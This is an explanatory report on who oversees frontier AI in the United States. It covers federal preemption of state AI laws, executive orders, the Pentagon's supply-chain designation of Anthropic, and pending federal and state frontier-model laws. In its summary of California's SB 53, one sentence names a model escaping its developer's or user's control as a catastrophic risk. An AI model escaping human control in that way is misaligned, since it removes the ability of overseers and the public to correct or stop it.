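# Who oversees frontier AI in the United States: federal preemption, divided authority and executive pressure on developers

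## How US law divides authority over frontier AI

A frontier model is a general-purpose artificial intelligence model that is among the most capable of its time. A few companies build such models in the United States, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. No single federal statute settles who oversees them, though Congress could put one body in charge. Several states have passed laws governing frontier developers. Federal agencies have older powers over government contracts, exports, consumer fraud and computer crime, and can use them when an AI company's conduct falls within those areas.

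In 2026 two federal departments used such older powers against a frontier developer. The Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War) declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over the company's limits on military use of its model Claude, and in June the Commerce Department used an export-control letter against a frontier model. Meanwhile, the White House was trying to override state AI laws. Whether officials may do these things depends on how the Constitution divides power between the federal government and the states, and between the president and Congress.

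### When federal law displaces state law

States have a general power, called the police power, to govern for public health, safety and welfare. The federal government has only the powers the Constitution grants it, but under the Supremacy Clause a valid federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it. Lawyers call this preemption. *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), a primer for members of Congress, sorts the Supreme Court's cases on it into express, field and conflict preemption.

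Express preemption, the plainest of these, occurs when Congress writes into a statute that states may not regulate some matter. After deregulating air travel in 1978, Congress barred state laws "related to a price, route, or service of an air carrier", and the Supreme Court later held that this prevented states from enforcing their own guidelines on how airlines advertise fares. How much state law is preempted depends on the statute's wording, and "related to" is broad. A railroad safety statute is narrower, displacing a state rule only once there is a federal rule "covering the subject matter". Under that statute, the Court rejected a claim that a train had been going too fast, because federal speed limits existed, but allowed a claim about inadequate warning devices at the same crossing.

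Courts can infer field preemption without such a clause where federal regulation is so pervasive, or the federal interest so dominant, that Congress must have meant to leave the states no room. Arizona made it a state crime for foreign nationals not to carry the registration papers that federal law already required. In 2012 the Supreme Court struck down the provision, even though it matched the federal rule, because states cannot regulate a field Congress has occupied, even in ways that agree with federal law.

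Conflict preemption applies when a state rule conflicts with a federal one. For example, federal law requires generic drugs to carry the same label as the brand-name drug. When patients sued generic makers under state law for not providing stronger warnings, the Supreme Court held that federal law preempted the suits because the companies could not lawfully have changed the labels on their own. A state law can also be preempted when a company could comply with both state and federal law, if the state law would obstruct what Congress was trying to achieve.

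Much of the argument over AI bills is about whether a federal rule should be a floor, meaning a minimum that states may exceed, or a ceiling, which forbids states to demand more. For example, if Congress required developers to report serious safety incidents within ten days, a state could shorten the deadline to three days only if the federal rule were a floor.

Congress sometimes makes this choice explicitly. The federal hazardous-waste statute lets states impose stricter requirements, while the meat-inspection statute bars them from imposing any "in addition to, or different than" the federal ones, even where a slaughterhouse could easily meet both. Where the text is unclear, judges have to work out its purpose, and their answers are hard to predict. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the plaintiffs claimed that a car without a driver's airbag was negligently designed. The claim failed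 because federal regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose among several restraint systems, partly to hold down costs and let the public get used to airbags, so the Court treated the regulation as a ceiling. In *Williamson v. Mazda* (2011), the Court let a similar claim about a rear seatbelt proceed because the choice regulators had offered carmakers was a minor matter of design and cost.

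Some judicial doctrines protect state law from federal preemption, but not dependably. Courts sometimes presume that Congress did not mean to displace the states' police power unless that purpose was "clear and manifest". Adkins and colleagues found that the Supreme Court invokes this presumption inconsistently, and several federal appeals courts have stopped applying it to express preemption clauses since a 2016 decision. The Court also tends to read narrowly the fields that federal law occupies. Nuclear safety is a federal responsibility, yet the Court upheld a California law that blocked new nuclear plants until the state was satisfied about waste disposal, because the state's motive was economic. It also let stand a jury's award of punitive damages against a laboratory for contaminating a worker with plutonium. A broad federal AI statute would probably also leave much general state law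 in force, unless Congress wrote otherwise.

Federal officials so far have very little legal basis for preempting state laws on frontier models. Congress has not passed a statute on frontier developers that contains a preemption clause, or created a regulatory scheme pervasive enough for a court to infer that federal law occupies the field. Federal testing is voluntary, so it imposes no duty on developers that a state duty could contradict.

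### What an executive order can and cannot do

An executive order is a president's published instruction to the executive branch. Officials must follow it as far as the law allows. It does not bind state legislatures or, by itself, private companies.

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, aimed at state AI laws, on 11 December 2025. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), invokes authority from "the Constitution and the laws of the United States" and names no particular statute in that clause. Bullock (2025) concluded in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* that the order "does not, and could not, preempt any state AI laws", and that it does not purport to. According to the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, the Justice Department must base any challenge to a state AI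 law on a federal statute or constitutional provision, and the order supplies neither.

Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that EPIC has contested every federal preemption move since December 2025. EPIC is right that a president cannot erase state laws, but an agency's regulation can preempt them, just as a statute can, if Congress gave the agency power to issue it. The order's instructions to agencies therefore matter. They include work on a federal disclosure standard that might displace state ones, lawsuits against states, and threats to their grant money. All of these depend on what Congress has already authorized.

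### Where a president's power over a company comes from

A president's power over a private business must also come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution. The Supreme Court applied this rule in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* in 1952, after President Truman ordered the seizure of most of the country's steel mills to head off a strike during the Korean War. The Court ruled against Truman because he had neither source of authority. Courts still use the scale that Justice Robert Jackson set out in a separate opinion in the case. A president's power is strongest when Congress has authorized the action and weakest when the action goes against Congress's expressed will. Where Congress has been silent, the outcome is uncertain.

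An administration therefore does better in court when it can cite a statute for its action. On 27 February 2026, Trump posted an instruction that every federal agency stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth posted that the Pentagon would label the company a supply-chain risk. *Anthropic Designated a “Supply Chain Risk”* (Mortlock, Mosman and Levine, 2026), a law firm's alert to government contractors, noted that neither man cited legal authority. The Pentagon's formal papers, which followed in March, cited two procurement statutes that let the government exclude a supplier whose product endangers its systems. Officials had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial supply for national defense, but according to Lawfare, a site on national security law, they had apparently dropped that idea before the posts.

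The government can exert some influence over developers without a special statute. Like any large customer, it may decline to buy a product, ask a company for a favor or criticize it in public, although the Constitution forbids officials to punish a company for its speech. The term "executive pressure" covers federal officials' use of contracts, licences, requests or threats to change what a developer does, outside any statute on AI oversight.

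### The usual checks on agencies

Even when a statute authorizes an agency to make binding rules, the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 usually requires it to publish a proposal and take comments first. The agency must also give reasons for its decision. Anyone the decision harms can then ask a court to set it aside as arbitrary or beyond the agency's legal power.

These protections are weakest in the areas of law that officials have used against frontier developers. The Act's comment requirement does not apply to rules about contracts or military and foreign affairs. Congress also exempted most export-control decisions from the Act's procedures and its provisions on court review, so a company's main remaining argument against such a decision is that officials violated the Constitution or plainly exceeded the statute.

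Supply-chain exclusions follow their own procedure. A company ordinarily receives notice and a chance to respond first, but an agency head who finds an urgent national-security interest can act before hearing from the company. The company then has 60 days to petition the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*). Anthropic filed its petition on 9 March. According to its brief to that court (Anthropic, 2026), the Pentagon's written determination was dated 3 March but arrived on 19 March, ten days after the company had filed.

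NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* quotes the judges who first considered the case as saying that it raised "novel and difficult questions", including what makes an interest urgent enough to justify such "truncated statutory procedures". In September the court ruled two to one for the Pentagon.

### Which federal body may do what

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed in June 2026, assigned new AI security tasks to several departments but gave no agency new power to compel a developer. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the result as voluntary oversight that stops short of licensing. The table lists those tasks beside the powers that come from statutes.

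| Federal body | What it may do to a developer | Source of the power | Written for AI models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce: Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) | Require a licence to export specified technology or software, or to release technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States (a "deemed export"); impose a licence requirement on one company by letter (an "is-informed letter") | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | No |
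| Commerce: the standards institute NIST and its model-testing unit, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Test models by agreement with the developer; publish standards and guidance | NIST's own statutes; National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 | In part, and only for voluntary work |
| Pentagon, as a buyer | Choose suppliers, negotiate terms and end contracts; exclude a company from contracts and subcontracts as a supply-chain risk | Procurement law, including 10 U.S.C. § 3252 and 41 U.S.C. § 4713 | No |
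| Pentagon: National Security Agency (NSA) | Run classified tests of cyber capability and examine models that developers choose to share | Existing security powers; tasks under Executive Order 14409 | The order, yes; the statutes, no |
| Homeland Security: Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Direct civilian agencies to secure their own systems, which can mean removing a company's product; offer companies tools and warnings | Federal information-security law | No |
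| Treasury | Enforce sanctions; lead reviews of foreign investment in a developer; run a clearinghouse for AI-related security flaws | Sanctions and investment statutes; Executive Order 14409 for the clearinghouse | No, apart from the clearinghouse |
| Justice | Prosecute crimes such as computer fraud; bring civil and antitrust suits; sue states over their AI laws | General federal criminal and civil law | No |
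| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Investigate and sue over unfair or deceptive business practices | Federal Trade Commission Act of 1914 | No |

Only NIST's row includes a statute that Congress wrote specifically for AI. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act supports research and voluntary standards, but it gives no one the power to inspect a model or hold back its release. NIST got early access to major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI through an agreement with each company. The Congressional Research Service notes that these agreements did not cover every frontier developer or require anyone to publish the results.

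Every other power on the list was created for another purpose and applies only when a developer does something that triggers it. The FTC can act if a developer misleads its customers, BIS if it exports controlled technology, and the Pentagon if it sells to the military or to someone who does. Agencies can use such powers forcefully. In 2017 Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to remove the Russian company Kaspersky's antivirus software from their computers, and in 2021 an FTC settlement made the photo app Everalbum delete algorithms it had developed from its users' pictures. But neither agency was deciding whether a product was too dangerous for anyone to have, and no federal body has a statutory mandate to decide that about a frontier model.

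### What Congress and the states may do

Congress has the most options. Under its power over interstate commerce, it could require tests before release, create a licensing agency, set a floor or a ceiling for state rules, or limit how the president may use contracts and export licences against a developer. The Constitution lets Congress regulate people and companies but not give orders to state governments, so, as Adkins and colleagues explain, a court must be able to read a preemption clause as giving private parties a right or a duty. The airline clause qualifies because it in effect gives airlines a federal right to set fares free of state rules. A clause that simply ordered state legislatures to stop passing AI laws would be easier to challenge.

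Members of Congress have made several kinds of proposals. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed draft AI legislation that would preempt state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025 would require evaluation of certain models before deployment. None of these proposals had become a federal standard by early December 2026, when Smith wrote in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026) that the November elections could bring one but would not end the patchwork of state laws.

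States need no federal permission to regulate developers that do business with their residents. Schmidt, in *Trump's Executive Order Signals Federal Disruption for New State AI Laws*, lists several major state AI laws that took effect on 1 January 2026. The most important state laws for frontier models are California's SB 53, which took effect that day, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Besides preemption, the main constitutional limit on such laws is the dormant commerce clause, a doctrine that lets courts strike down state laws that interfere too much with interstate trade, even where Congress has not acted.

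The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz has argued that some state AI laws fail this test because they burden the national market and do little for safety. The firm relies on *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), in which the Supreme Court rejected an Arizona rule that would have required growers to pack their cantaloupes inside the state. Under *Pike*, courts can strike down even a law that treats in-state and out-of-state businesses alike if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" relative to its local benefits. Bullock thinks this argument is weak. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Court held that state laws are generally safe unless they purposely discriminate against outsiders, and the *Pike* opinion itself recognized safety as an area where local regulation has long been proper. A law that applies equally to all frontier developers therefore looks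 fairly secure on this ground, though one that burdened only out-of-state developers would probably be struck down.

### Chronology, December 2025 to December 2026

- 11 December 2025: Trump signs Executive Order 14365 against state AI laws.
- 1 January 2026: several major state AI laws take effect.
- 9 January: Attorney General Pam Bondi sets up a task force to sue states over such laws, according to Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape*.
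- 27 February: Trump tells federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology.
- March: the White House publishes its proposed national framework for AI legislation, as the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) records.
- 9 March: Anthropic challenges the designation under section 4713 in the D.C. Circuit.
- 26 March: a federal judge in California temporarily blocks the separate designation under section 3252.
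- 8 April: the D.C. Circuit declines to pause the section 4713 designation, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026).
- 2 June: Trump signs Executive Order 14409 on advanced AI and cybersecurity.
- 4 June: Roll Call reports the Obernolte–Trahan draft.
- June: the Commerce Department sends its export-control letter.
- August: federal agencies finalize, but do not publish, a voluntary framework for early government access to models with strong cyber capabilities.
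- Late August: the California judge finds that the Pentagon illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism.
- 25 September: the D.C. Circuit upholds the section 4713 designation, a ruling covered by Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*.
- 13 October: Anthropic asks the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, according to Krumins (2026), in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.
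- November: Democrats win control of both chambers of Congress from January 2027.
- Early December: Congress still has not enacted a federal standard.

People responding to these events have taken four positions on who should hold authority over frontier AI. Supporters of a national standard want Congress to replace state AI laws with a single federal rule. Defenders of state authority want states to be free to regulate frontier developers, with any federal rule setting only a minimum. A third group would rely on the executive branch and its existing national security powers. A fourth group wants a new statute that gives the executive defined powers over frontier models and limits how it may use them.

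## The case for one national standard that replaces state AI laws

Supporters of a national standard include President Trump, his advisers and some members of Congress from both parties. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, stood beside Trump at the signing of the December 2025 order against state AI laws.

Supporters of a single national standard mainly argue that AI models cross state lines. A developer usually trains one model and offers it everywhere, because building a separate version for each state would be expensive. If a large state demands a change in how developers train their models, people in the other 49 get the changed model too, though they had no say in the law. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls AI development "an inherently interstate phenomenon" and concludes that states should not regulate it. It adds that development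 affects foreign policy and national security, which are mostly federal responsibilities.

Supporters also worry about compliance costs and competition with China. According to the order, 50 sets of rules make compliance harder, "particularly for start-ups", while American companies are racing foreign rivals. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, asked for "one national policy — not a 50-state patchwork of laws" in an interview for Fox News' *White House unveils its first federal AI framework*. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, warned of "falling behind China through a patchwork of fifty different state laws" in Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026).

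Obernolte and his Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, also argue that a national rule would protect more people. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), a law firm's guide to their draft bill, quotes their op-ed: "Protections that depend on your zip code are not enough." Most states have no law on frontier models, so a federal one could be stricter than what most Americans have now. Supporters of a single rule disagree about how strict it should be.

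### How much of a patchwork exists

States enacted 145 AI laws in 2025, over 50% more than the year before, according to a count by the tracking firm MultiState that S&P Global reported. In June 2026, Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a data-privacy nonprofit, told the Associated Press that legislators had introduced more AI bills than in the previous year (ABC News, *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging ahead*, 2026).

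The cost of these laws to developers is much less clear. The order and the White House framework both cite burdens without estimating them, as did the House sponsors when they released their draft. A count of laws is a poor substitute for an estimate, because it includes rules on matters such as children's chatbots and hiring software that require little or nothing of a company training a frontier model.

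Only a few states have laws written for frontier developers. In June, DLA Piper listed California, New York and Illinois, whose governor was about to sign a bill. The three laws are very similar, so a company that complies with one already meets much of what the others require. Bullock describes California's SB 53 as a light-touch law that requires the kind of safety protocols every frontier developer already publishes. The start-up argument is weak here too, because these laws put their main duties on large developers.

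The patchwork argument is therefore stronger as a prediction about state laws on frontier models than as a description of the current ones. Illinois requires independent audits, which the other two states do not, and later states could add conflicting demands. Congress could prevent that by preempting state laws now, or it could wait to see whether it happens.

### The Justice Department and Colorado

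The December order tried to act on the patchwork argument before Congress did. It gave the attorney general 30 days to create an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" would be to challenge state AI laws. It suggested two grounds for a challenge, that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce or that existing federal regulations preempt it. Bullock expected the task force to find few good cases, because there was little federal AI regulation that could preempt state laws, and a company facing an expensive law with such an obvious legal flaw could have sued already.

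xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, brought the first case on 9 April 2026, when it sued Colorado over a 2024 law against "algorithmic discrimination". The law covered AI systems used for decisions such as mortgage lending, student admissions and hiring, and required their developers and users to take reasonable care to prevent unlawful discrimination. xAI argued that developing a model is an "expressive act" protected by the First Amendment, and that Colorado was forcing it to change its training data and instructions to suit the state's views on race and fairness. JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* reports that the company wants the court to apply strict scrutiny, which would require Colorado to show that its law serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means.

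On 24 April the Justice Department asked to join the suit on xAI's side. This was its first intervention in a case against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). In its announcement, the Justice Department (2026) argued that Colorado violated the Equal Protection Clause by making companies prevent unintentional differences in outcomes between groups, and by exempting algorithms designed to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. The announcement did not rely on either of the grounds that the order had suggested.

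A federal win on that theory would do little for developers who object to frontier laws, because those laws concern catastrophic accidents and misuse and do not classify anyone by race or sex. xAI's speech argument could reach further, because if a court agreed that training a model is protected expression, developers could try the same argument against safety rules. A rule about securing a model's weights would be harder to describe as a rule about speech.

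No court has ruled on either theory. Within days, xAI, the Justice Department and Colorado's attorney general jointly asked the court to suspend the case's deadlines because the legislature might replace the law. Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung agreed. According to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026), the order bars Colorado from penalizing violations that occur up to 14 days after the court decides whether to grant xAI a preliminary injunction, a temporary block while the case continues.

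Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May. It relies mainly on notices to consumers. For three years, companies also get 60 days to correct a violation before the attorney general can act. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) disliked the rewrite. Its *Colorado legislature again amends landmark AI law* notes that the legislature removed many of the provisions xAI had challenged, which may leave the court with nothing to decide on some or all of the claims.

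The suit is nevertheless still open, though on hold. LawFuel reports that the pause on enforcement also covers the replacement law, and that xAI must request its injunction within 28 days after Colorado finishes the detailed rules. The attorney general has to write them by 1 January 2027, when the law takes effect. In *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor's enforcement blocked*, McDermott expects both xAI and the Justice Department to challenge the replacement law as well.

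National Law Review attributes the effort to replace Colorado's law partly to pressure from the administration. But Colorado was unusually easy to influence. Polis had criticized the law after signing it, and had supported a Republican proposal for a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation because he hoped it would get rid of the law. Illinois legislators, by contrast, passed their frontier bill almost unanimously that same spring, despite the order.

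### The Commerce list and the broadband money

The order gave the Commerce Department until 11 March 2026 to publish an evaluation identifying "onerous" state AI laws, including any that required models to alter truthful outputs or required companies to make unconstitutional disclosures. The task force could then sue over those laws, and federal agencies could use the evaluation when deciding which states received funding.

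A leaked draft of the order had criticized California's SB 53 by name and mocked the idea of catastrophic risk from AI. The signed version dropped both passages. Bullock inferred that the administration would probably still target SB 53, but was no longer virtually certain to. Commerce's list would have settled the matter, but the department missed its deadline, as Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported in April. Broadband Breakfast's late-November review of the year's main attempts to override state laws included the order, the White House framework and a proposed statement from the Federal Trade Commission, but no Commerce list.

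The money at stake comes mainly from the Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment program, or BEAD, which Congress created in 2021 with $42.45 billion to extend internet access. About $21 billion of that is "non-deployment" money, left over after funding the states' plans for building networks. The order directed Commerce to make states with listed laws ineligible for the non-deployment money "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". It also directed every agency to consider similar conditions on its discretionary grants. According to Bullock, such grants make up more than a quarter of the roughly $1 trillion that state and local governments receive each year.

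Bullock thought this section had the most potential to affect state laws, because a state might drop a bill to protect its grants even if the condition attached to them was illegal. The threat is worse for small rural states than for California or New York, which can afford to lose the money, so it would be least effective against the states with frontier laws.

It is uncertain whether the condition would survive in court. Congress wrote a formula for dividing the BEAD money and did not authorize Commerce to withhold it over AI policy. The order tries to connect the two by claiming that fragmented AI rules threaten broadband construction. Bullock found this hard to take seriously, since a transparency law for AI companies would not obviously stop anyone from laying cable. States also have a recent precedent from a federal court in Rhode Island, which in November 2025 struck down the Transportation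 Department's attempt to make its grants depend on cooperation with immigration enforcement. The court found that the department had exceeded its statutory authority, acted arbitrarily and violated the constitutional limits on spending conditions.

States suing over BEAD would have a harder time. Congress exempted the program from the Administrative Procedure Act, and in suits under the BEAD statute, courts can overturn a funding decision only for corruption, fraud or similar misconduct. States would have to persuade a court that their claims fall outside that statute. Even if they won, they might wait years for the money.

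So far Commerce has not applied the condition to anyone. Its telecommunications agency, the NTIA, postponed its guidance in March to review comments, according to Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding, State AI Laws* (2026). In September it decided to spend some of the $21 billion on homes and businesses that still lacked service, and put off guidance on other uses until it knew the cost. Broadband Breakfast's *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says* reports that this round could take about nine months. Keith (2026) reports in *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* that states were still waiting at the end of September, when senators pressed the agency for an answer. Stateside's *Broadband Funding Advances, Digital Equity Returns* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had told senators in February that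 states would get to keep the money.

The White House has also tried to persuade Republican-led states to change AI bills it disliked, according to Axios, which called the approach "whack-a-mole". A governor who wants the president's support may listen, but such requests have no legal force and leave existing laws in place.

### The FCC and the FTC

The order also gave instructions to two independent commissions. It told the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, or FCC, to begin considering a national disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. That standard could matter more to frontier developers than any other part of the order, because the California and New York laws are largely about disclosure. But the FCC's 90 days begin only when Commerce publishes its list.

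The FCC would also need a statute that lets it regulate AI. The Communications Act covers telecommunications services, and an AI model is not one. Courts have become less willing to let agencies find large new powers in old laws, and since a 2024 Supreme Court decision they no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. Bullock notes that even Lawrence Spiwak, a lawyer who strongly supports preemption, called the attempt to use the Communications Act this way "a Quixotic exercise in futility".

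On 1 July, nearly four months late, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) voted 2–0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement. The FTC reasons that a company deceives consumers if it secretly distorts its model's answers to serve an ideological aim, and that a state law pushing companies to do this would conflict with the federal ban on deceptive practices and so be "impliedly preempted". Its example was Colorado's AI Act, which the state had replaced in May. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption of State AI Laws* (2026) traces the proposal directly to the order, which had also singled out Colorado.

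EFF (2026), a digital-rights organization, told the FTC that it cannot preempt state AI laws that Congress has not displaced, and EPIC made the same point. Both groups had opposed the administration's approach. Even an agency with the authority to preempt state laws has to exercise it, usually by making a binding rule. A policy statement only announces how the agency reads the law, though companies could still cite it when they ask a court to block a state law.

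The theory also has factual problems. Bullock points out that the original Colorado law forbade only discrimination that was already unlawful, and nothing in it required a model to produce a false answer. A company could also avoid deceiving its customers by telling them how its system worked. As far as Bullock knows, the FTC has never used its ban on deception to preempt a state civil rights or consumer protection law. Even if a court accepted the theory, it would not obviously apply to a frontier law, because a duty to publish a safety plan or report an accident does not change what a model tells its users.

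### Preemption without a federal duty

The last part of the order directed David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, and Kratsios to draft legislation for Congress that would set a national framework and preempt conflicting state laws. The order barred them from proposing to preempt lawful state rules on child safety, on state governments' own purchase and use of AI, or on computing infrastructure, apart from general permitting reforms. These exceptions apply only to the proposal, so they would not stop the task force from suing over a child-safety law or an agency from withholding a grant because of one.

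The resulting four-page framework, which the White House published on 20 March, keeps similar exceptions and adds others for zoning and general laws, such as those against fraud. Outside these exceptions, states could not regulate AI development, unduly burden the use of AI for things that are legal without it, or penalize a developer when someone else breaks the law with its model. The last limit would matter if, for example, an attacker used a frontier model to disable a hospital's computers and the state wanted to penalize the model's developer.

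The framework offers little in exchange on frontier safety. It calls on Congress to make sure national security agencies have the expertise to understand frontier models and plan for the dangers, partly by consulting developers. It would not require developers to test their models, publish safety plans or report accidents, and it opposes creating any new federal rulemaking body for AI.

This is why critics complain that preemption came before any federal duty existed. The administration's allies in Congress had already tried and failed in 2025 to pause state AI regulation through a budget bill. Bullock argues that "federal framework" had by then become a euphemism for preemption, and that the December order was clearly meant more to eliminate state laws than to create federal policy. EPIC called the March framework "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems".

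In the order, the administration argues that excessive state laws threaten innovation now, so officials must check the worst of them until Congress acts. This argument is reasonable for a law that seriously distorts a product, but much weaker for the frontier laws, which require large developers to provide documents and reports, most of which they can already produce. If those laws disappeared without a replacement, general laws on negligence and fraud would remain, but these usually apply after someone has been hurt.

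### The Great American AI Act and its successor

Obernolte and Trahan's draft Great American AI Act, released on 4 June 2026, addressed part of this complaint by combining preemption with federal duties. It would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development of" any AI model for three years, unless Congress renewed the provision. "Development" meant whatever a developer did before deploying a model. States could still regulate deployed products, such as companion chatbots, and enforce laws of general applicability.

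DLA Piper concluded that the draft could displace all three state frontier laws. In return, the draft would have imposed federal duties based heavily on those laws. It would have required large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Every frontier developer would have had to publish transparency reports on its models and report critical safety incidents to the director of CAISI, the Commerce Department's model-testing center.

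The draft would also have established CAISI in statute and given it a new supervisory role. Its director would license private auditors, called independent verification organizations, and large frontier developers would have to hire one. Twice a year, and whenever the director asked, the auditors would check whether a developer was complying with the law and taking adequate precautions. They could refer violations to the US attorney general and to state attorneys general, and would have to do so if they found an imminent catastrophic risk. Developers that broke the rules would face civil penalties.

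The draft preempted state laws on the development of any AI model, but its safety duties covered only frontier developers. Trahan's office acknowledged that it would override a California law requiring AI companies to publish summaries of their training data, according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The audit and transparency duties would also expire after three years, and Congress would have to act again to keep either those duties or the preemption.

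The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours, and the Associated Press described "withering criticism" from leading members of both parties. White House support was also in doubt because the administration had been skeptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

On 23 July Obernolte, Trahan and the same four co-sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. Representative Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that the bill would preempt state law only where it created federal rules. States could not impose new substantive obligations on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risks from frontier models, independent audits of those models or incident reporting. The preemption clause targeted the California, New York and Illinois laws but spared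 general laws, protections for minors and rules for businesses that use AI.

The bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and puts heavier duties on companies that spend more. A "large" developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development, measured over three years. It must publish a safety framework and undergo an annual compliance audit. A "very large" developer, with revenue above $5 billion and spending above $10 billion, must also let an independent verification organization assess its precautions continuously. These thresholds largely address the concern about start-ups, though a small company that trained a covered model would still have to publish reports and disclose incidents.

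The bill would transfer supervision from CAISI's director to a new under secretary of commerce with power to make rules. This is hard to reconcile with the White House's request for no new rulemaking body. The bill went to two House committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no further action.

Trahan then moved further from the administration's position, publishing a new summary on 19 November that calls for "floor preemption", which would make the federal rules a minimum. The bill will have to be reintroduced when the new Congress meets in January, with Democrats in control of the House. A federal floor would give people in every state some protection, which was Obernolte and Trahan's original argument, but it would not give developers a single rule. They would still have to follow stricter state laws, and someone would have to decide which laws counted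 as stricter. A law with a shorter deadline for reporting accidents but a narrower definition of an accident could be more protective in one case and less in another.

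## The case for letting states regulate frontier developers

Defenders of state authority point out that Congress has not passed a law on frontier models. When JB Pritzker, the Democratic governor of Illinois, signed his state's frontier law on 6 July 2026, he said that "Congress and the president ought to be passing similar legislation". According to the Daily Herald, he blamed their failure to do so on special interests that profit from having no rules. State Senator Mary Edly-Allen, who sponsored the bill, argued that safeguards should be in place "before a preventable catastrophe occurs" (Illinois Senate Democrats, *Edly-Allen’s landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*).

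States can act without waiting for Congress because their police power already covers public safety. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, relied on the same idea when he sued OpenAI in November. He argued in his office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from the company's "unsafe experiments".

State laws are also easier to inspect and contest than informal federal oversight. Federal agencies have not published the voluntary framework they finalized in August, whereas anyone can read a state statute, and a company that objects to one can sue. The public can also see how a state law changed, as with New York's RAISE Act. The legislature passed it in June 2025, the governor signed it that December after negotiating changes, and an amendment containing those changes became law on 27 March 2026 (Pozza, Scott and White,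 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The amendment cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*).

The fullest defense of the state approach is *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. It argues that lawmakers risk entrenching bad policy if they write rules too early and leaving people unprotected if they write them too late. It proposes letting companies design their own precautions, requiring them to disclose the evidence, and giving public bodies the power to check it. One of the writers has since joined the California office that receives incident reports, and another has joined Anthropic.

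### What California requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) covers anyone who trains a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Most of its duties apply to "large" frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

The law addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines narrowly as the risk that a model could, in a single incident, materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or escape the control of its developer or user. Lawful activity by the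 federal government does not count.

California requires a large developer to publish a safety framework explaining how it tests for dangerous capabilities, what precautions it takes, how it protects unreleased model weights from theft, and how it manages the risks of using its models internally. The developer must then follow the framework. The state does not set a level of acceptable risk, so a company with a weak framework could still comply with the law if it addressed the required topics and did what it had promised. It could also weaken the framework later if it published the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

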